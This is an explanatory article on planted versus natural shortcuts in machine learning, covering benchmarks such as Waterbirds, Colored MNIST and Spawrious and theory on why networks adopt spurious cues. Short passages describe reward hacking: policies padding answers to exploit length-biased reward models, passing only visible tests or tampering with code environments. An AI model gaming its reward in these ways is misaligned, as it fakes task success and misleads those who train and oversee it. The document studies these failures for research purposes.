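# Planted Shortcuts as Testbeds and How Well They Represent Natural Ones

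## What planted and natural shortcuts are

In machine learning, a shortcut is a cue that lets a model score well without the ability the score is supposed to measure. Researchers plant some shortcuts themselves. For *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) pasted the hospital tag "MGH" onto the hand X-rays of every pre-pubescent patient in a training set. Their networks then classified most tagged X-rays as pre-pubescent, whatever the bones looked like.

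Other shortcuts arise unintentionally. Reward models score a chatbot's answers to train it to give better ones, and they have often favoured long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested an older reward model that did no better than chance at telling right from wrong solutions to school maths problems. However, it readily preferred the right solution once the researchers had padded it.

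Much of the research on finding and removing shortcuts uses planted ones, but deployed systems fail because of natural ones. Anyone who relies on these tests therefore needs to know whether success against planted shortcuts predicts success against natural ones.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label or the reward in training but is not what the task is about, so a model that relies on it fails when the correlation no longer holds. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were always in the other two corners. Position and shape therefore both predicted the label, and nothing in the training data showed which one the network was meant to learn. The network did very well on new pictures with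 the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned the positions and not the shapes.

What counts as a shortcut thus depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally defines a correlation as spurious if it is between the target and features that are not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. If the task were to sort photographs by habitat, the water behind a duck would be a relevant feature and the duck would be a spurious one.

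A natural cue is a shortcut that arose by accident from the way people collected or labelled the data or designed the reward. Some natural cues reflect real patterns in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time on water. Others come from sampling, as when every waterbird picture in a collection carries a photographer's signature. A planted cue is a shortcut that experimenters deliberately put into the data or the reward, so they know where it is.

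### Training, groups and scores

Most classifiers learn by ordinary training, which the papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It adjusts the model to make its average error over all training examples as small as possible. A model can have a low average error and still fail badly on a rare kind of example. For the Waterbirds benchmark, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, placed birds from one photo collection on backgrounds from another, so that waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds mostly over land. A group is all the examples that share one combination of label and cue (here, the background), so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a model that got all 56 wrong would lose about 1.2 percentage points of average training accuracy.

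After ordinary training, a standard image network averaged 97.3% accuracy on new Waterbirds images but scored 60.0% on its worst group. Because average accuracy can be high even when a model does poorly on one group, shortcut benchmarks usually report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

A mitigation is a training method or later correction meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts. Sagawa and colleagues studied one that minimises the mean error of whichever group currently has the highest, rather than the average error over all training examples. Together with a strong penalty on large weights, this brought worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 84.6%, compared with 21.3% for ordinary training under the same penalty. The method requires knowing the group of every training example, which is easy when the researchers pasted in the backgrounds themselves but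 impossible when nobody has noticed the cue.

### Rewards and reward hacking

Chatbots and other agents also learn by reinforcement learning. The model tries out answers or actions, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. The model under training is the policy. Where no program can check an answer, the reward usually comes from a reward model. Its builders collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which one people prefer, and fit a score r such that the probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)). The policy π then maximises

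E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer, the KL term measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point π₀, and β sets the price of moving. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use this form to study what happens when someone corrects a flaw in r.

Reward hacking means earning high reward through a flaw in the reward without doing the intended task. If the reward r gives too much credit for length, padding is the easiest way to raise the score. Unlike a classifier, which only has to fit the examples it receives, a policy produces its own examples and can drift towards whatever the reward overvalues. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the reward model's score typically keeps rising while the real quality of the answers eventually declines.

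The term covers several behaviours. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, lists exploiting a learned reward, passing only a program's visible tests, tampering with the environment where code runs, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. It advises against pooling them into one rate. The counterpart of the pasted hospital tag is a planted loophole, a flaw that researchers deliberately leave in a reward or training environment so they can count how often a policy exploits it.

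### Degrees of artificiality

Shortcut cues range from wholly artificial to wholly natural, with several steps in between. At the artificial end, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added "#0" and "#1", tokens invented for the experiment, to film reviews and online comments. They sampled texts from the real data, inserted a token at a random place in each, and set the label to match the token, whatever the text said. These new examples enlarged the dataset by a fifth. In harder versions, a token determined the label only if a second token was also present, or the order of the two tokens determined the label.

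Waterbirds is closer to a natural shortcut, because real birds do appear in front of lakes and forests. Only the pairing of a particular bird with a particular background is artificial. The X-ray tag belongs at this level too, since hospitals do mark their images. A dataset is semi-synthetic when an experimenter has altered real data in these ways.

Researchers can also plant a shortcut without editing any images, by choosing which ones to train on. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar did this in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) with COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. For each of 13 pairs of objects, they drew training sets of 2,000 images. Depending on the set, 2.5% to 97.5% of the images with the second object also contained the first. Selecting images avoids the risk that an edit itself becomes a cue. For example, if researchers hide people behind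 grey boxes only in pictures that contain a tennis racket, the grey box predicts the racket.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, selected patients in the same way. In one training set, sex matched the diagnosis of heart failure perfectly. They scored models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it (0.5 is chance). On a test set where sex and diagnosis were unrelated, the model trained on the skewed set scored 0.66, while one trained on a set without the skew scored 0.81.

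At the natural end, researchers study correlations that already exist in the data. CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, has 162,770 training images, of which 1,387 show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair and measured 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on the worst group. Chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs are a medical example. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) explains that doctors insert the drain after the diagnosis, so a model that relies on drains can miss patients who have not yet been treated. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network with an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without.

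These natural cues were already known, since someone had to notice the drains and label them before anyone could compute the two scores. A natural dataset is also not automatically a good test. Stanford HAI describes work by Olawale Salaudeen, Sanmi Koyejo and colleagues on benchmarks for distribution shift, meaning a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it is tested on. In many of the image datasets they examined, a model that uses every correlation in the training data, including shortcuts, still does well on the new data.

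### Why researchers plant cues

Researchers plant shortcuts mainly because, with a natural cue, nobody knows for certain what the model is using. Bastings and colleagues wanted to compare methods that highlight the words behind a classifier's decision. Of four common methods applied to one film review, one gave "eastwood" the highest importance of any word, two gave it the lowest, and one placed it in the middle. Without independent knowledge of what the classifier relied on, they could not tell which was right. After planting "#0" and "#1", they knew which tokens a correct method should highlight.

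Planting a shortcut also lets researchers train a comparison model on the same data without it. Bastings and colleagues trained a second version of each classifier on the unaltered texts. On test sets where only the planted tokens indicated the label, the classifiers trained with planted cues scored at least 99.7%, while those trained on the unaltered texts scored 50%, which is chance. Researchers can't make this comparison for most natural cues because nobody has a version of the data without the cue.

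Researchers can also adjust the strength of a planted cue. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) places pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and adds a cue, which is a coloured patch, a matching background or an overall tint. The cue agrees with the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of images, a rate called its predictivity. With ten classes, chance agreement would be 10%. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) built easy, medium and hard versions of a dog-breed task with misleading backgrounds. On the hardest version, none of the mitigations they tried exceeded 70% accuracy with a standard network.

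Such experiments are also small enough to repeat many times. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 questions, half factual and half mathematical, to train a language model that could call a web search or a Python interpreter. In each run they attached one tag to all the questions of one type. They measured the tag's effect with counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of inputs that differ, as far as possible, only in the cue under study. When the factual questions in training carried a tag resembling a web-index label, the trained model searched the web on 40.1% of school maths problems with the tag and on 0.9% of the same problems without it.

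But models do not always use a planted cue. In the same study, tags that hinted at programming had almost no effect on the maths questions, although the imbalance in the data was identical. The model had made little progress on those questions, and Yang and colleagues suspect that a model must become good at using a tool before a cue can trigger that use. Jabbour and colleagues saw no drop in performance when pacemakers predicted heart failure, although few of their patients had a pacemaker and the uncertainty was large. Of the 13 object pairs in the COCO experiment, five produced little or no loss of accuracy even at the strongest correlations. Plumb and colleagues left those five out of their later comparisons, which was sensible but means that their benchmark contains only cues that a model readily uses.

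Unlike natural shortcuts, planted ones depend on the experimenter's choice of cue. Bastings and colleagues concede that nobody can adequately describe the full range of possible shortcuts, and they used only words because their highlighting methods work on words. Adebayo and colleagues chose signals confined to a known part of the image because that made the correct explanation easy to define. Choosing cues for convenience favours ones that are single, simple and plainly irrelevant.

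Natural cues often have none of these properties. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type as separate biases that reward models can have. Lamparth and colleagues point out that such features correlate with one another and carry some real information about quality. A long answer is sometimes better because it explains more, whereas a hospital tag carries no information about the age of a hand.

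### Three meanings of "representative"

The statement that planted cues represent natural ones can be a claim about causes, about the ranking of mitigations or about detection.

Saying that planted shortcuts represent natural ones can mean that models adopt both kinds of cue for the same reasons. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) names three factors that should determine how a shortcut benchmark behaves: how well the cue predicts the label, how difficult the intended task is, and how easily the given model can extract the cue (its availability). For example, a model that receives only greyscale images cannot use a digit's colour, however well colour predicts the label. If the same factors govern natural cues, we can draw general lessons from experiments that vary them artificially.

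Pedersen and colleagues looked inside MedCLIP, a medical image model, for signs that real shortcuts behave like planted ones. In earlier work, red squares planted in X-rays had affected a network's confidence in its later layers, while planted diffuse noise had affected it in the earlier ones. MedCLIP's confidence on collapsed lungs with drains rose in the later layers, as it had for the squares, and the researchers conclude that planted and real shortcuts behave similarly. The evidence is thin because confidence also rose late on collapsed lungs without drains, and the automatic drain labels for healthy lungs were unreliable. Of five images the team inspected by eye, three contained a drain that the labels had missed.

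The ranking claim is that the mitigation that works best against planted cues also works best against natural ones. Anyone who picks a method from a benchmark table relies on this claim. Rankings can differ even between established benchmarks. Bell and colleagues found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark.

As a claim about detection, it means that a tool or a human auditor finds natural cues as often as planted ones. This depends heavily on what the auditor already knows. Adebayo and colleagues found that explanation methods could expose a visible tag if the user already suspected it, but not reliably if the user didn't know what to look for.

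One of these claims can hold while another fails. In the COCO study, the planted and natural cues were both everyday objects that occurred together in photographs, so the causes were plausibly alike. Yet the earlier method with the best average accuracy on the controlled training sets did slightly worse than no mitigation on the full collection, with an average precision of 44.7 against 46.2 on balanced test data. Its results varied considerably between runs, and it also had to handle many cues at once on the full collection, so the difference may not be due to the cues being natural.

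Mitigations could likewise rank the same on planted and natural cues even if a detection method works on only one kind. For example, a heat map might reveal a tag in the corner of an image but not a slight blur across the background. Detection can also work equally well on both kinds even when the causes of the model's reliance differ. A test that adds or removes a cue and counts the changed answers will detect reliance on the cue, whatever caused it, as long as someone thinks to test that cue.

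## Theory: why a model takes one cue and not another

Whether a model adopts a cue depends on the cue's predictivity, its availability and the difficulty of the intended task. Theory and small experiments suggest that it also depends on how many training examples contradict the cue.

### An example with two cues

Suppose a classifier has to sort 1,000 training images into two equally common classes. The object's shape points to the correct class in 80% of images, and this will stay true after training. A colour tint from the cameras points to the correct class in 90% of the training images, but this holds only while the same cameras are in use. Within each class, the errors of the two cues are unrelated.

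A classifier that follows shape gets 20% of the training images wrong, and one that follows colour gets 10% wrong. Combining the cues doesn't help, because colour is more likely to be right whenever they disagree. Training that minimises error therefore favours following colour alone, even though its link to the class is temporary. If that link later reverses, so that colour points to the correct class in only 10% of images, the colour classifier gets 90% of them wrong, while the shape classifier still gets 20% wrong.

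Now suppose the tint is faint, and the classifier misreads it in a fraction q of images. The colour it reads matches the label in 0.9(1 − q) + 0.1q = 0.9 − 0.8q of cases. Colour is less accurate than shape once q exceeds 0.125. At q = 0.2, following colour gives 260 errors, so the best rule is to follow shape, and reversing the link between colour and label no longer changes any answers.

Noise can also make the intended feature less reliable for the classifier. If shape determined the class perfectly but the classifier misread it in 15% of 1,000 images, following shape would produce 150 errors. Following a clearly visible tint would produce 100, so the classifier would still favor the tint.

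While the cameras stay the same, relying on colour is the better choice. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off of this kind for regression, where relying on a spurious feature can lower the error on new data that resemble the training data. Results on an ordinary test set are therefore no reason to drop the cue.

### Simplicity bias

The colour example assumes that training finds the rule with the fewest errors, but neural networks sometimes learn a simpler rule that makes more errors. The tendency of standard training to find simple functions is called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measured how strong it can be.

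They defined a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify examples as accurately as that feature allows. If all negative examples lie to the left of zero and all positive ones to the right, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in five bands, the boundary needs four. Each example in their datasets had 50 features, one that needed a single piece and 49 that needed four. Every feature predicted the label perfectly on its own.

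Shuffling an input's values among the test examples breaks its link with the label, so a drop in performance shows that the trained network used that input. Shuffling the simple input reduced the networks' performance to chance, while shuffling all the complex inputs had no effect, even when there were 249 complex inputs and only one simple one.

In a harsher version, the simple input predicted the label in only 95% of cases, while the complex inputs, now with seven bands, predicted it in every case. The networks still relied on the simple input alone and reached about 95% accuracy on new data. When the researchers removed the simple input, the same networks reached 100%, so they could learn the more accurate rule.

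Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in images that joined a handwritten zero to a car, or a handwritten one to a truck. The networks used only the digit. One of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had no digit to rely on.

Generalizing from these datasets to natural shortcuts depends on the hypothesis, which Shah and colleagues state openly, that spurious features in real data are simple. Researchers have tended to test simplicity bias on data designed to make this true. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier studies used semi-synthetic images because features are easier to define in them.

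### Relying on a cue without needing it

Simplicity can't explain every failure. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why classifiers rely on a shortcut even when the intended feature is simple and determines the label perfectly. They studied tasks that met five conditions:

- The intended feature determines the label.
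- Its distribution is the same in training and testing.
- Within each class, the cue is independent of the intended feature.
- The cue takes only two values in training.
- The model receives the cue and the intended feature as separate inputs.

The smallest such task has four distinct points, one for each combination of label and cue. A maximum-margin classifier places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, and on these four points it gives the cue no weight, however strongly the cue correlates with the label. Nagarajan and colleagues identified two mechanisms that explain why real classifiers do give it weight.

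The geometric mechanism depends on the size of the weights. In experiments on digits and small photographs, a linear classifier needed larger weights to separate a larger dataset. Let w_all be the smallest weights that separate all the training examples using only the intended feature, and w_min the smallest that separate only the minority that contradict the cue. The minority is small, so w_min is much smaller than w_all. A classifier can therefore keep its weights small by using the cue for the majority and the intended feature for the rest.

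With r = ‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖ and cue values of −1 and +1, they proved that the weight on the cue satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_cue ≤ 1/r − 1.

If r is 0.04, the weight on the cue is at least 0.6. Reversing the cue then shifts the classifier's output by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify the examples nearest the boundary, which have a margin of 1. If the minority is as hard to separate as the whole dataset, r is 1 and the weight on the cue is zero.

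The statistical mechanism arises because training stops after a finite time. At the start, every example has about the same influence, so the average update moves the weight on the cue in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the cue's predictivity. This factor is 0.8 at p = 0.9 and zero at p = 0.5. Later updates correct the early reliance on the cue, but they become smaller as the training error falls. The cue's share of the output shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving the share requires squaring t.

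To isolate this effect in neural networks, the researchers built a dataset with equal numbers of examples that agreed with the cue and contradicted it. They then duplicated the agreeing examples until they outnumbered the contradicting ones 10 to 1. Duplicates don't change the geometry, yet networks trained on the enlarged dataset relied more on the cue.

Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that models fail through more than one mechanism even on the simplest tasks, and they question whether one mitigation can address them all. A mitigation may therefore score well on a benchmark whose planted cue works mainly through one mechanism but do little against shortcuts that work through others.

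### Predictivity against availability

Earlier studies had mostly varied predictivity, but Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, also varied availability, which is how easily a model can extract a feature. They generated examples from two hidden numbers, one for the intended feature and one for the shortcut. The sign of the intended number matched the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut number matched it at most that often. They multiplied each number by an amplification factor, spread it across 100 inputs and added the results. A larger factor made a feature more available without making it more predictive.

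The shortcut carries information in this task, so some reliance on it is reasonable. The researchers therefore compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier and counted only reliance beyond the optimal level as shortcut bias. When both features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more amplified one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a larger bias, while linear models had little.

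Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide two-layer networks, which behave approximately like a fixed mathematical function called the neural tangent kernel. They proved that these networks are biased towards the more available feature if they use ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero for negative inputs, but not if they are linear. The ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a·μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of its class averages from zero. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28, and 85% to μ = 1.04. By this formula, the network becomes more sensitive to an 85% shortcut than to a 90% intended feature once the shortcut's amplification is more than about 1.24 times the intended feature's.

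On Waterbirds photographs, too, a standard network relied on the background more than the background's predictivity justified. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on birds with misleading backgrounds. A network trained to predict which CelebA portraits people had labelled attractive also relied too much on smiles. This case is closer to a natural shortcut, although the researchers still set the strength of the correlation by choosing the images.

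Predictivity and availability can't always be separated. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks on data that form clusters, most of which share the shortcut. The networks learned the features of the larger clusters faster, and those features kept more influence after training. A cue can become more available simply because more examples contain it. This doesn't contradict the result of Hermann and colleagues, because the preference comes from the imbalance between clusters rather than from amplification. The preference remained even when the researchers limited the margins, as some mitigations do.

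Other recent work also finds that networks learn shortcuts faster early in training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that very wide networks fit a frequent and strong spurious feature faster than the intended one. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) attributes the difference to variance, because networks first learn the features that vary most across the raw data, which are often colours or backgrounds.

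### Counterexamples, difficulty and the amount of data

Examples that contradict the cue partly determine whether the intended feature can catch up. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, varied the number of such examples along with the difficulty of the task and the size of the model. In their synthetic data, one binary property influenced another, so a model could guess the first from the second. They also added examples in which they broke this link.

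On the easy task, where a straight boundary could separate the classes, models trained in the ordinary way did not take the shortcut until about 99% of the examples had the link. On a harder task with a winding boundary, models relied on the shortcut more as the boundary became more complex, and larger models relied on it less than smaller ones. When the classes overlapped, so that no boundary could separate them perfectly, larger models relied on the shortcut more, especially if few examples broke the link. The effect of model size can therefore reverse between a planted task with perfect labels and a natural one in which the intended feature is noisy.

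LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that a two-layer ReLU network can fail to learn the true rule when too few training examples contradict a shortcut. The label depends on whether two inputs differ (the XOR function), and a third input, the cue, matches the label in all but a fraction λ of examples. If λ is small enough, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue matches the label and 0% on examples where it doesn't. Without the cue, the same amount of data would be enough to learn XOR.

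Both features grow early in training, but the cue has a large head start. Once the network is confident about the majority examples, they produce little further correction, and learning of XOR stalls. In simulations with more counterexamples, the network eventually learned XOR but kept the cue in a separate group of neurons.

LaBonte and Muthukumar also give a formula for an idealised single neuron, in which XOR catches up at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the share of examples that contradict the cue. The rate is about 0.40 when that share is 10% and 0.09 when it is 1%. A planted cue with no counterexamples is therefore a much harsher test than a natural cue that fails one time in ten.

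More data can help or hurt. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. A rule costs L bits to describe, plus an average of h bits for each of the N labels, because a less accurate rule leaves more to correct:

total cost = L + N·h.

Suppose a colour cue is right 90% of the time and encoding each label with it takes 0.47 bits, while a shape rule is right 99% of the time and takes 0.08 bits per label. If the shape rule itself takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it needs fewer bits in total after about 2,600 examples. If colour is right only 80% of the time, the shape rule needs fewer bits after about 1,600.

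The formula also predicts an opposite effect. A shortcut that is complex but highly predictive needs too long a description to be worth using on a small dataset, but becomes worthwhile on a large one. Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on coloured digits with added watermarks, which a network could exploit only by memorising many patterns. Across their settings, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. With enough data, the networks switched from the digit's shape to the watermarks. A small experiment with a simple planted cue would miss natural shortcuts of this kind.

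### The same cue in a different model

How available a cue is depends on the model as well as the cue. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with fully connected networks. The label depended on whether the number of ones in a hidden half of a bit string was odd or even. Longer strings made this feature less available, and random errors made it less predictive. The Transformers handled errors better than the fully connected networks did, but handled long strings worse. They also had about 35 times as many parameters and were trained with different settings, so architecture may not explain the whole difference.

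Paren also notes that researchers do not agree on what makes a feature simple. Some have counted the straight pieces in a boundary, others the parameters needed to learn the feature, and others have measured the length of its shortest description. These measures probably agree in many cases, but nobody can yet look at a natural cue and calculate how available it is to any model.

Pretraining complicates the comparison further. According to Marty and colleagues, complex features are easier for a pretrained model to learn because it has already absorbed much of the structure in its data. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) likewise argues that pretraining a model to fill in missing words protects it against simplicity bias.

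*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on earlier evidence that two things predict a feature's influence: how easily researchers can extract it from the pretrained model, and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide for it. It reports a similar bias in fine-tuning with rewards. However, *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) cautions that this idea doesn't carry over easily to models that learn from examples in a prompt.

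The proofs cover much smaller systems. Nagarajan and colleagues prove their theorems for linear classifiers, Shah and colleagues and LaBonte and Muthukumar prove theirs for networks with one hidden layer, and the kernel results assume very wide networks. Experiments on larger networks often agree with these results, which makes the mechanisms plausible there, but the exact thresholds don't transfer.

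### When a planted cue can stand in for a natural one

These results imply that a planted cue is a reasonable stand-in for a natural one when the two cues are similarly predictive and available, and the intended tasks are about equally difficult. The comparison has to use the same model, with the same pretraining, and a similar amount of data. Bell and colleagues, whose statistic K measures similar factors, give the related advice to choose a mitigation using the benchmark that most resembles the problem at hand.

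If the natural cue is already known, researchers can check how well the planted cue matches it. They can count how often each cue agrees with the label and estimate its availability as Marty and colleagues did, by shuffling everything except the cue and measuring how quickly the model learns from it. To see how difficult the intended task is, they can train the model on data in which the cue carries no information.

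The hospital tag from the X-ray experiment would probably be a poor stand-in for a chest drain. The tag was on every image in its class and always looked the same, whereas drains vary in appearance and aren't in every image. A fainter tag on only some of the images would be a closer match. But if the model learned to recognize text during pretraining, even a faint tag may be easier for it to detect than a drain.

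A planted cue can match a natural one in predictivity and availability and still represent it poorly if the natural cue is partly valid. The word "not" in a film review affects the meaning, but its effect depends on the words around it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes such features from irrelevant ones. Balancing the training data made irrelevant features harder to extract from the model's internal representation, but the partly valid ones could still be extracted. A mitigation that erases a cue entirely can therefore look ideal on a meaningless planted token and still remove useful information from real text.

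Cues that are spread over many features are also hard to imitate. Marty and colleagues compare rules that use separate features, but acknowledge that a real model may blend several partly predictive ones. Even a planted cue can involve more features than it appears to. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most of their cat and dog photographs blue and the rest green, with no correlation between tint and label. When they tinted all the test images green, accuracy still fell by at least 20 percentage points. They traced the drop to a correlation between the label and a difference between colour channels that was too subtle to see in the pictures.

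The hardest natural cues to represent with planted ones are those that nobody has identified. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) examines when a reward model can separate real preferences from spurious ones. The separation is possible under fairly mild assumptions if researchers know the spurious attribute, such as length, and can measure it, which is always true for planted cues.

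If the attribute is unknown, the proof by Ng and colleagues needs several human labellers who all respond to the qualities that matter but share no spurious preference. If every labeller favours longer answers, nothing in the data distinguishes this bias from a real preference. Their experiments cover the case where the attribute is known.

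## Training experiments with planted cues in images and text

Researchers test whether a network adopts a particular cue by planting the cue in a training set, where it is linked to the label, and then breaking that link in the test set. If accuracy falls when the link breaks and the task is otherwise unchanged, the network relied on the cue. How well the result generalizes to other networks depends on how the researchers planted the cue.

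### Colored MNIST

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits in shades of grey. For *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) turned it into a task with two classes, called Colored MNIST:

1. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 the other.
2. They flipped each label with a probability of 25%, so the digit points to the final label in only 75% of images.
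3. They coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the final label in 80% of images in one training set, 90% in a second training set and 10% in the test set.
4. They trained a small network on both training sets and tested it on the third.

The flips and the colour errors are independent, so the expected make-up of 1,000 images from each set follows by multiplication:

| Which cue gives the right label | First training set | Second training set | Test set |
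|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 600 | 675 | 75 |
| Only colour | 200 | 225 | 25 |
| Only the digit | 150 | 75 | 675 |
| Neither | 50 | 25 | 225 |

A rule that follows colour gets 800 images right in the first training set and 900 in the second, while a rule that follows the digit gets 750 right in each. As in the earlier example with a camera tint, combining the two cues does not improve accuracy. In the test set the digit rule still gets 750 right, but the colour rule gets only 100.

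After ordinary training, the network scored 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. Following colour alone would have given 85% and 10%. The network probably gained its extra training accuracy by memorising some of the flipped labels, and its extra test accuracy suggests that it used the digits a little. A network that saw only greyscale images scored 73.0% on the test set, close to the 75% that the flipped labels allow, so colour caused the first network's poor test score.

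The experimenters flipped a quarter of the labels, which made colour more predictive than the intended feature. The result confirms that networks follow the more predictive of two easy cues, but it gives little evidence of what they do when the intended feature is reliable.

The two training sets also differ in how often colour matches the label, so a method can look for features whose relation to the label changes between sets and discourage their use. Natural data often lack such a difference. Arjovsky and colleagues built a method of this kind, and it reached 66.9% on the test set. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) tried variants of the benchmark, including some in which colour had the stable link with the label and the digit did not. The method failed most clearly in those variants, so its success on the original depended partly on which feature the designers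 had chosen to keep stable.

### Waterbirds

In Waterbirds the intended feature is reliable. Sagawa and colleagues took bird photographs that came with an outline of each bird, cut out the birds, and pasted each one onto a photograph of an ocean, a lake or one of two kinds of forest. They labelled seabirds, such as gulls and puffins, and waterfowl, such as mallards, as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds had a water background and 95% of landbirds had a land background.

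*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) gives the sizes of the four training groups:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Classifying the 4,795 images by background alone gets 4,555 of them (95%) right and every image in the two small groups wrong. Since recognising the bird can be enough to classify every image correctly, Waterbirds tests whether a network relies on a cue it doesn't need.

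For the test set, Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird equally between land and water backgrounds, which gave them enough images to measure accuracy in the rare groups. They point out that they could do this only because they made the images themselves, whereas they could not produce more blond men for CelebA.

How much the background harms accuracy depends heavily on how long the network is trained. The standard network that scored 60.0% on its worst group had made 300 passes over the training data. After a single pass, the same kind of network scored 6.7% on its worst group, although its average accuracy was already 93.8%. This fits the theoretical result that networks learn a frequent, easy cue first and the intended feature later. It also means that no single figure can describe how strong the Waterbirds cue is.

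The 240 images in the small groups also make a large difference. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, the method that minimises worst-group error scored 82.2% on the worst group when trained with these images and 27.6% when trained without them. Without them, the background predicts the label perfectly in the training data, so the method has no group with a misleading background to learn from.

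Making a dataset by hand can also introduce cues that nobody planned. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) found that the original script identified waterbirds by searching for fragments of species names. The fragment "tern" also occurs in "Western", so the script labelled two landbirds, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee, as waterbirds. Correcting the error lowers the share of birds labelled as waterbirds from about 23% to 21.1%. The mislabelled birds look like landbirds but usually appear against water backgrounds, which match their incorrect labels. The error is small, but it further rewards networks for using the background, in a benchmark that was meant to have only known cues.

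Waterbirds was still in regular use in November 2026, even though the best methods leave little room for improvement on it. Lynch and colleagues cite a worst-group accuracy of 90.5% for a version of the worst-group method, and gave this as one reason for building a harder benchmark. Bell and colleagues also found that methods rank differently from one benchmark to the next, so a high score on Waterbirds is weak evidence of how well a method will handle any other cue.

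### Spawrious

Lynch and colleagues made their benchmark, Spawrious, with the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion, which let them put any dog in front of any background without cutting and pasting. They wrote a prompt template with slots for the breed, fur, pose, place and time of day. A second model captioned each picture, and the researchers threw out those whose captions did not mention a dog. The benchmark contains about 152,000 images of four breeds in six kinds of scenery.

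In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own main background in training. On the hard setting, 97% of bulldogs in one training set and 87% in another appear in a jungle, and the rest appear on a beach, a background all breeds share. Dachshunds mostly appear on mountains, labradors in snow and corgis in deserts. In the test set, each breed appears on a background that belonged to another breed in training. For example, all the bulldogs are on mountains.

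In the many-to-many version, a pair of breeds shares a pair of backgrounds. In the hard setting, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on beaches and in snow during training, while labradors and corgis appear on mountains and in deserts. The pairs swap backgrounds for the test. The network can't tell a bulldog from a dachshund by the background alone, so it has to learn something about the dogs. But it can still use the background to rule out two of the four breeds, and in the test the correct breed is one of those two.

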